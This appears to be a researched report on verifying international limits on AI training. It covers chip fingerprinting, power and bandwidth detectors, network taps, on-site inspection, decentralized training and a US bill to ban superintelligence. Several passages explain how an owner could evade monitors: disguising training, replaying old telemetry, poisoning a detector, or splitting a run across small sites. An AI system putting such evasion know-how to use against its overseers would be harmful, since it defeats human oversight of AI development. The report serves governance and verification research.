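Late detection can still deter if the penalty is large enough. In the paper's terms, a rational state cheats only when

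chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain.

If a developer has a 95% chance of being caught training a model in secret, a penalty worth one-nineteenth of the gain is enough to deter it. The penalty must equal the gain if the chance is only 50%. There may be no penalty that large if the secret model would give its owner a decisive lead.

### A visible site with unknown work

Observers can often tell that a data centre is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. These signs don't show how heavily the chips are being used. Average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. A single site may also serve several customers, under contracts that are often secret.

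Outside evidence is enough to establish that Colossus 2 exists, is operating and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in days. To learn whether it had done so, an inspector would need access to the machines or trustworthy records of what they computed.

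## Checking what the chips in a known data centre are doing

An inspector inside Colossus 2 could not tell by looking or listening whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The owner's records would show which, if a rival could trust them. Letting the rival inspect the computation itself would expose the model's parameters, the training data and the customers' messages, which few companies or governments would accept. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the work on a chip without seeing its content.

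### Fingerprints of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that many later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is an early language model from DeepMind.) It has six steps:

1. Governments track every advanced AI chip from the factory, so that inspectors have a list of who owns which.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model held in its memory and computes a hash of it. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip keeps the hash.
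3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular saved copies of the model.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching transcript. Inside a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, they rerun a few short stretches of training and compare the results with the saved copies.
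6. Programs in the same cluster check whether the run broke a rule, such as a FLOP limit, and report only the verdict.

The snapshots come at random times, so the owner cannot load harmless parameters just before each one. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its security, but Shavit expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice.

The inspector has to find only one chip from a forbidden run. If a share q of the chips took part, n random checks find at least one of them with probability

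1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips were used in a hidden run (q = 1%) and the inspector checks 300 at random (n = 300), the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips used in the run, so 300 checks give this chance of finding a run on 10,000 chips among a million. If the same 10,000 were hidden among ten million, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks. Some chips used in the run will also hold no fingerprint. At a rate of one snapshot every ten days, about 5% would have none after a month, which lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 94%.

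Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would have to check to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. The inspector would check about 60 chips a year for an owner of 100,000 chips, and about 6,000 a year for an owner of ten million. He estimated that monitoring the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. He assumed a world stock of ten million chips, but Epoch AI now estimates 20.2 million, which would double the number of inspectors needed if nothing else changed.

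Finding a violation in time is harder. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and Colossus 2 trains a model to twice that. Only fingerprints saved during the second half of the run are evidence of a violation. That half takes about 2.6 days, and 23% of the chips save a fingerprint during it. Checking a dozen chips at random would have about a 96% chance of finding one of these fingerprints, but an inspector who came once a month would usually arrive after the owner had copied the finished model elsewhere. Shavit proposes aiming to detect runs at a fraction of the limit and checking chips continuously.

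Recomputing part of a run is the least settled step. Two runs that start from different random parameters end in different, equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare with (*SciCheck*, 2026). An inspector can reproduce a few steps from a known starting point, but only to within small rounding differences, and so has to accept near matches. A cheat could try to exploit this with a false transcript. Researchers had already fooled the earlier method that Shavit drew on, and he left the design of a method that could withstand cheating by a state as an open problem.

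One defence is to make developers commit to a hash of their data and settings before a run begins. In 2023, Shavit could not see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model produces the training data during the run, and this gap matters more now than it did then.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a similar combination of fingerprints and occasional replays on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and found that it placed little burden on the developer. Their method was meant for scientists checking one another's results, so it did not have to withstand a hostile government. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is 250 times the size of their largest.

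### What the designs of 2025 would need

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work is what the owner claims, whether it complies with the rules, whether a known data centre did anything undeclared, and whether there are hidden sites. Three of their six verification layers rely on people and three on machines. Chips can record their own activity, as in Shavit's scheme. Network taps can copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors such as power meters can measure how hard the chips are working. A secured cluster can recompute samples of the declared work.

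The sensor layer depends on compute accounting, in which the owner shows that declared work used nearly all the available chip-hours. The largest sites need the most exact accounts, because the same unexplained percentage amounts to more chip-hours there. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million. If the owner accounts for 95% of the hours, the remaining 3.6 million a month would take more than a year and a half to add up to a forbidden run. At Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, the remaining 5% is about 40 million hours a month, enough for a forbidden run in under two months.

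Baker and colleagues think that recording on the chip itself could leave the smallest margin of error, but this method requires trust in the companies that design and make chips, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. Taps and sensors can be added to existing hardware. All three methods could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on access, arguing that advanced technology is often unnecessary if inspectors can enter a data centre. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that each group can serve customers but cannot easily join the others in a large training run. Most of the other methods they review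 need years of research.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the most demanding assumptions. It assumes that training can be spread over small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty must cover even secret military and intelligence work. Harack, Trager and colleagues still think states could verify rules for data centres. Their plan needs simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in every data centre, plus one data centre that all sides have examined, where confidential checks can run. They judge that such rules are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

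Another option is to build the monitor into the chip's package. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a small security processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-proof casing. It can report what the chip has done or block it from doing certain things. However, rival blocs would need to trust whoever makes the processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that they could design it together, or that each could supply its own processor and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The second design would remove the need to trust the other bloc's processor, but both blocs would still have to trust the casing.

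Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Inspectors who tested one device in a thousand would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices at this stage. That is too low to rely on alone, so Aarne and Petrie add independent testing of every processor and random allocation of devices to customers. Chips already sold without the feature would need a separate register.

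| Approach | What the parties must trust | What must be built | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on the chip (Baker and colleagues) | Chip designers and factories | Secure features in new chips | After major research progress |
| Taps, or sensors with recomputation (Baker and colleagues) | Devices both sides have vetted, and a secured cluster | Taps, sensors, clusters and analysis software | After major research progress |
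| Chip counts and cameras (Scher and Thiergart) | Inspectors with access to the site | Almost nothing new | At once |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | The security processor and its casing | A device for each chip or group | Under two years to design and test |
| Monitoring hardware and a joint data centre (Harack and colleagues) | The joint data centre | Both | Within five years of serious effort |
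| FlexHEG in new chips (Aarne and Petrie) | The design, the factory and the casing | A shared standard and factory oversight | A basic version fairly soon, high assurance later |

These estimates assume that governments are already trying. A five-year programme begun today would finish in late 2031, long after Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated. For an agreement in the next year or two, the practical choices are inspectors, cameras and sensors that can be attached to existing machines.

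### Telling training from inference

If an agreement bans large training runs but allows inference, an inspector could start with a simpler test, since they may only need to know what kind of work a chip is doing. In a large training run, many copies of the model have to exchange corrections after every step, while copies that serve customers can work independently.

Training creates far more network traffic than serving customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections is about 1.3 terabytes, so sending and receiving a set every ten seconds takes about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving customers at 10,000 tokens per second each, with two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second.

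Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a small version with two machines and four chips. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, compared with 10 kilobytes for inference. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would stop a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. Image generation came close to the limit, with peaks of 700 kilobytes, and loading a model at the start exceeded it. The biggest threat to the method is training that needs less communication. One such technique cut traffic about a hundredfold in their test, but the basic limit was still effective against it. The test also trusted the machines' own reports of their traffic, so a real system would need either secure reporting or a physical limit that the owner could not remove.

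Electricity offers another clue. Chips in a large training run work hard together, then draw less power while they exchange corrections, about once a second. Four groups have tried to detect training from such patterns, using different instruments:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use.
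- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around one chip's power cables.
- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a similar probe with a detector that had learned only what permitted work looks like, so it needed no examples of cheating.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on a whole facility.

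| Study | Test | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | With disguised runs included, 98.2% accuracy and 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% caught for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 98% caught, after an added rule for the hardest disguise |
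| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training caught | The same for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute readings | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of readings caught, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

Scher and Thiergart had expected that classifying work by power use would be difficult if a state was trying to cheat. These results are better than they expected, but none comes from a working frontier data centre. The probe studies measured individual chips under controlled conditions. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility and had to invent their own model of inference's power use. Rahman works for MIRI, which wants an international halt, and a MIRI staff member supervised the bandwidth test, so outside groups should repeat the experiments.

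Even a highly accurate monitoring system can produce too many false alarms to handle. If 3.1% of checks gave a false alarm, checking every chip once in a compliant data centre with 100,000 chips would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them. A facility meter that gave a false alarm on 1% of its five-minute readings would raise about three a day at every compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many readings. With this method, only 3 of 2,000 simulated compliant sites triggered an alarm in a day. Combining readings delays detection, but a few hours or a day matters little for a training run that lasts weeks.

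The tricks that Gargiulo and Kulp used to disguise training also slowed it by 28% to 69%. The one that worked best against the facility meter required 93% more compute to reach the same result, at least for a very small model. A state that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept using nearly twice the compute, so the meter would have to be one of several checks.

A more basic weakness of the built-in readings is that the owner controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings from permitted work. A probe owned by the inspector avoids this, but someone has to install and guard it. The owner could also mislead the detector that learns from permitted work by secretly training a model while the inspector records what normal use looks like. The detector may then treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

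Even a perfect detector would provide only part of the information needed to enforce most slowdown rules. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a site may have permission for fine-tuning or small training runs, which their meter would also detect without showing their size. Much of reinforcement learning is inference. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would have to know which model was running and for whom.

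### Keeping the evidence on site

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that broad measures, such as the share of compute spent on training, are too coarse for rules of that kind. He works for MIRI and wants a record that can identify each piece of AI work but never leaves the data centre.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for the device that would make the record. The device sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. The inspector receives the hashes and the owner keeps the data. If the owner later changed the data, it would no longer match the hash. The inspector then picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which reruns the work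 and reports only whether it matches what the owner declared.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave. The two sides don't need a processor they both trust, which avoids the problem of who would make it.

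The device would make it hard to bring a forbidden model out of the data centre, or to use it from outside, without leaving a record, but it would not stop an owner from training one inside. An owner who kept the model inside and had it do research there would still have to explain the results that came out. Taps on the cables between the chips could detect the training directly, but they would have to handle far more traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions about whether the optical signal stays strong enough after splitting and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

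Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype network taps, and that Amodo has also built a bandwidth limiter. Cankaya and colleagues aim for a full system that can be installed within weeks or months and costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these targets.

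### Inspectors on the premises

All these devices need people to guard them. In Cankaya's plan, guards and sensors would continuously monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch and the cables to the taps, and would watch for unexplained radio or sound signals. Inspectors would examine a random sample of components and check who made them. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector confirms a chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for tampering. If the owner does not want foreigners in the building, staff can remove the server's storage and send the rest of the server to a neutral site.

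States have accepted close inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses this example in a study of 33 arms-control treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95% of agreements between two states. Agreements with more members used inspectors from an international body about half the time, partly because such a body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

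An AI inspectorate would have trouble finding staff, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Its inspectors also couldn't learn anything about the model a server is running by examining the outside of the server, whereas missile inspectors could learn a lot by measuring what was on a truck.

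Some treaties also let a member demand a challenge inspection, which is a surprise visit to a suspicious site. Members have seldom demanded one. A request is a public accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to make one when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. In an AI agreement, the suspects would include the United States and China themselves, so smaller members would have even more reason not to request an inspection.

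Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. The false-alarm rate then matters diplomatically, because a threshold set too low will keep sending inspectors to honest sites, and members will press to raise it. If it is set too high, a patient cheat can stay below it. The parties would have to agree on the threshold in advance, using tests on real data centres that nobody has yet carried out.

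### When better checking means better spying

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. The article uses the example of talks on banning nuclear tests. Verifying a ban required on-site inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

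He argues that access that reassures one side also reveals the other's secrets, such as how fast it can mobilise its chips or which sites do intelligence work. The inspected state therefore restricts what it shows, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because software that finds a forbidden run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from it. States must also consider what a future system might learn from data stored today.

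The evidence on power sensors partly supports Daley. Gargiulo and Kulp's fast probe appears to make disguises much harder than the slow built-in readings do. But other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters, and some have reconstructed users' text. The same probe could therefore improve both detection and spying. This conflict may be partly avoidable, since Gargiulo and Kulp could discard all but one in 256 of their measurements with little loss of accuracy. They did not test how much a spy could learn from the measurements they kept.

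His argument applies less well to designs based on hashes. If an inspector using Cankaya's system wanted ten times as much assurance, the owner could answer ten times as many random challenges, and the sealed facility would still report only whether each answer was correct. The extra checking takes computing time but need not reveal more of the model. Lawfare published the more general argument that one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to the other, so the United States and China could check each other without giving up their secrets.

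A hash check might fail because the owner cheated, a cosmic ray changed a bit or the software had a bug. Cankaya says the two sides must agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear finding of error or malice. These steps would weaken the owner's privacy protection when trust is lowest. An inspector who wanted secrets would have a reason to dispute results, and an owner with something to hide could blame a malfunction.

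Physical security creates a similar conflict. Hashes reveal little about the work, but Cankaya's system still needs vetted guards and inspectors around the machines. He suggests using teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Daley accepts that a cryptographic protocol can limit what a check reveals. But he argues that governments would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, just as seismograph data could not settle whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections or seven. He wants designers to measure what information each method leaks, including what someone could learn by combining it with other data, and to let the inspected party see what was collected. He would also have experts from both sides test the methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists spent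 two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban.

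## Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can find a large data centre and, with access, check what it is being used for. A developer might avoid needing one by spreading a training run over many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Start-ups already train models this way openly, mostly to pool computers that no single group could afford. None of their models is close to the frontier, but the methods are improving quickly.

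### Why chips sit close together

In ordinary training, the many copies of the model exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that needed about 235,000 steps. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending and receiving one set of 32-bit corrections takes

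2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. The whole run would take more than 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, gets round this by letting the copies differ for a while:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, up to several hundred.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which sums up all its changes in one set of numbers.
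4. The sites average these differences, use the result to update the shared model and start again.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced the method in *DiLoCo* (2023), where they matched the results of ordinary training using eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less. Researchers have since made each exchange smaller and less disruptive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to send one part of the model at a time while training continues.

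Splitting training across sites makes the model somewhat worse, because the copies at different sites drift in different directions and averaging them doesn't fully make up for this. Epoch AI estimates, from measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single data centre to train an equally good model. Larger models seem to lose less quality.

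### Models trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest such run by compute. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. Each participant sent only one number in 64, using 14 bits per number instead of 32, which made each exchange 146 times smaller. They also exchanged results only once every 30 steps, so overall they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent everything at every step.

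Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Training over the internet therefore produced a sound model, but one about three years behind the frontier.

In Covenant-72B, every participant had to hold the whole model in memory. Other projects divide the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a model of 100 billion parameters this way at about 65% of data-centre speed. The test lasted two days and was stopped after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. *Agora* (2026) describes a longer run, Pluralis-8B, on volunteers' machines.

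| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Where it trained | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (test) | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
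| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² |

In a competition that ended in August 2026, participants trained separately rather than in a joint run. They took the current best model, improved it and submitted the result, which replaced the old model if it predicted text measurably better. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the winning model, with only 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62% on 11 tests, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B. Participants chose their own data, hardware and training time, so a regulator would find it hard to add up the compute and compare it with a legal threshold.

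Shared training also makes it less clear who a regulator should order to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs by one large company across several of its own clusters from runs by a community over the internet. A regulator can order the company to stop, but in a community run like Pluralis-8B, no participant needs to hold the complete model, and the run can continue if some participants leave.

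### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B took little compute to train, even compared with models that are not at the frontier. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model that the open project Marin finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token, so the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B.

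At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Growth in internet runs may already have slowed. No larger run seems to have followed Covenant-72B in the nine months since March, although 20-fold yearly growth would have produced one more than nine times its size.

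Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will train frontier models this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Networks that pay participants can gather more hardware. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

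Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining. Each site can generate attempts at tasks using a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only those attempts. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to post-train a model with 32 billion parameters. Controls that depend on finding large sites would therefore probably fail first for post-training.

Frontier companies have a different reason to spread out, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that this much power is easier to get from several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across sites thousands of kilometres apart. But each site would use hundreds of megawatts, so satellites could easily find them.

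### What a hidden run would need

MIRI has studied the harder case of a developer who spreads out training to hide it. It had already drafted a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and would ban joint training across small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, April 2026) described a loophole in the draft, since inspectors who found one cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network. Rahman published the full analysis in May as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

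Rahman built a simulator and gave the cheat difficult conditions. No site may exceed the 16-H100 limit, each has a 100-megabit connection, and a regulator is actively searching. The cheat has up to two years. That limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth doing, since a run that takes too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money:

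longest run in years = 1 ÷ (ln h + ln s + ln m),

where h, s and m are the yearly growth factors for hardware, software and spending. At today's rates (1.37, 3 and 3.5), the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which gives two years. So a successful slowdown also gives a cheat more time, because a secret model takes longer to become obsolete.

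| Training compute, after losses from working apart | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | About 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP on small sites multiplies the hardware bill by more than 120, but improves the result only as much as tripling compute would for an ordinary developer. Small sites have too little memory for a very large model, so a cheating developer has to train a smaller one for far longer than is efficient. The cost would rise much less if the treaty allowed larger sites, so a strict registration limit is valuable even though it cannot prevent cheating.

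The lower rows of the table are much less certain than the upper ones. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that many copies. Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had predicted, and Rahman adjusted one setting to match. But the simulator assumes that the cheat never runs out of fresh text. By the usual formula, the largest run would process about 235 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Marin's, so it would probably have to repeat much of its data and end up with a worse model.

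Rahman also describes the two smaller runs as ways to get round MIRI's proposed treaty and the EU AI Act, and the largest as a way to get round California's SB 53. But no country has adopted the 16-H100 limit, and neither existing law requires owners to register small clusters, so the prices are best read as what it would cost to cheat on a future treaty.

### What would give it away

MIRI first responded by proposing to change the definition so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The April post says this would force anyone cheating to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. The full report gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The change would not affect the two-site run, which already fits within the memory limit.

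MIRI relies on tracking nearly all existing chips from the day the agreement starts, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. It concludes that with these measures combined, training spread over many small sites is "highly unlikely" to stay secret. Rahman is more cautious and finds that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

**Chips.** Training across many sites is inefficient, so a developer who cheats this way needs more chips than an ordinary developer. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 75,000 H100s, a noticeable share of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could not trace. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 540. A chip register would have to be almost complete to reveal a run that small, and smuggled chips would be missing from it. Rahman rates a register with location checks as highly effective against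 private groups and moderately effective against states.

Every site needs people to install and maintain it, any of whom could report it. Suppose each site has one insider, with the same 1% yearly chance of reporting as in the earlier example. Over two years, the chance that at least one reports is 4% with two sites, 50% with 34 and almost 100% with 625. If the memory limit raised the number of sites from 34 to 170, the chance would rise from 50% to 97%, which may matter more than the added cost. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to do little against states, which can keep their insiders out of a foreign programme's reach.

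A private company would struggle to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in chip purchases from auditors and banks, but a government could hide them in a military budget. Even $3.8 billion is only about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in five weeks.

Inspecting one site may uncover evidence that leads to the others. Frequent inspections have a precedent, since according to Rahman the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year under their last arms treaty. With some newer methods, training can continue after a few sites are lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

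**Network traffic** is the weakest clue. A site in the 10²⁵ FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits per second, well within what an American household can use, and encryption hides the content. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective against everyone. Slower connections would make cheating much harder, since at 10 megabits per second the same run would need 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion. That supports the similarly tight limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for known data centres. But inspectors cannot impose such a limit on sites they have not found, and Rahman considers it politically unrealistic to slow down everyone's internet.

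### Two sites or five thousand

Spreading training over many small sites can defeat controls on large data centres for runs of around 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used nearly half that amount in a public run whose participants did not need to know one another. In Rahman's model, two small sites would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in secret, so few people could reveal the run and there would be almost no visible signs of it.

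To carry out a banned training run of 10²⁵ FLOP across many small sites, a private group would have to buy more than 500 advanced chips and keep dozens of sites secret for two years, which would be risky under a treaty with a good chip register. A state with its own chips and loyal staff would have a fair chance of success.

At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, MIRI's confidence seems justified for private developers and plausibly for most states. The April post assumes tens of thousands of sites, but even the 4,706 sites in the full report would need thousands of workers and deliveries. A state that could manage this might do better to build one disguised data centre, which would need fewer chips and produce a better model.

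These boundaries will move as algorithms improve. Rahman puts current progress in pretraining at threefold a year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If a treaty slowed progress to 50% a year, the same tenfold drop would take nearly six years. By then the hardware for a secret run would cost about $31 million instead of $3.8 billion, even if chips got no cheaper. An agreement that began by monitoring large sites would have until then to register nearly all the chips at small ones.

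## Bills in the US Congress to block or ban frontier training

Finding a training run does little good unless someone has the legal power to stop it. In 2026 the American government used export controls to hold back finished models, but no statute clearly lets it stop a company from training a model. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a law that would give the government that power.

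### The Sanders–Casar ban

A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, according to its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause advanced AI development in general until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

A system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also count if it could devise and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

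A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke or tried to evade the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

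The pause has no end date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that Congress created in 2010, opened in 2011 and didn't issue its main mortgage rules until 2013. If the AI agency worked at that speed, the pause would last one to three years. The administration in charge of the agency could end the pause quickly by issuing minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

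The definition is the weakest part of the bill. Cappelletti describes the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability, and a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses the word "surpass". The summary's wording, "match or exceed", is much broader. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. If that argument succeeded, the agency would have to supervise the destruction of those models.

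Developers also cannot measure a model's abilities before they train it, so a company could commit the crime without knowing. The clause about easy modification prevents a company from stopping just below the limit and leaving the last step to its customers, but it also makes it even harder to predict whether a model will exceed the limit.

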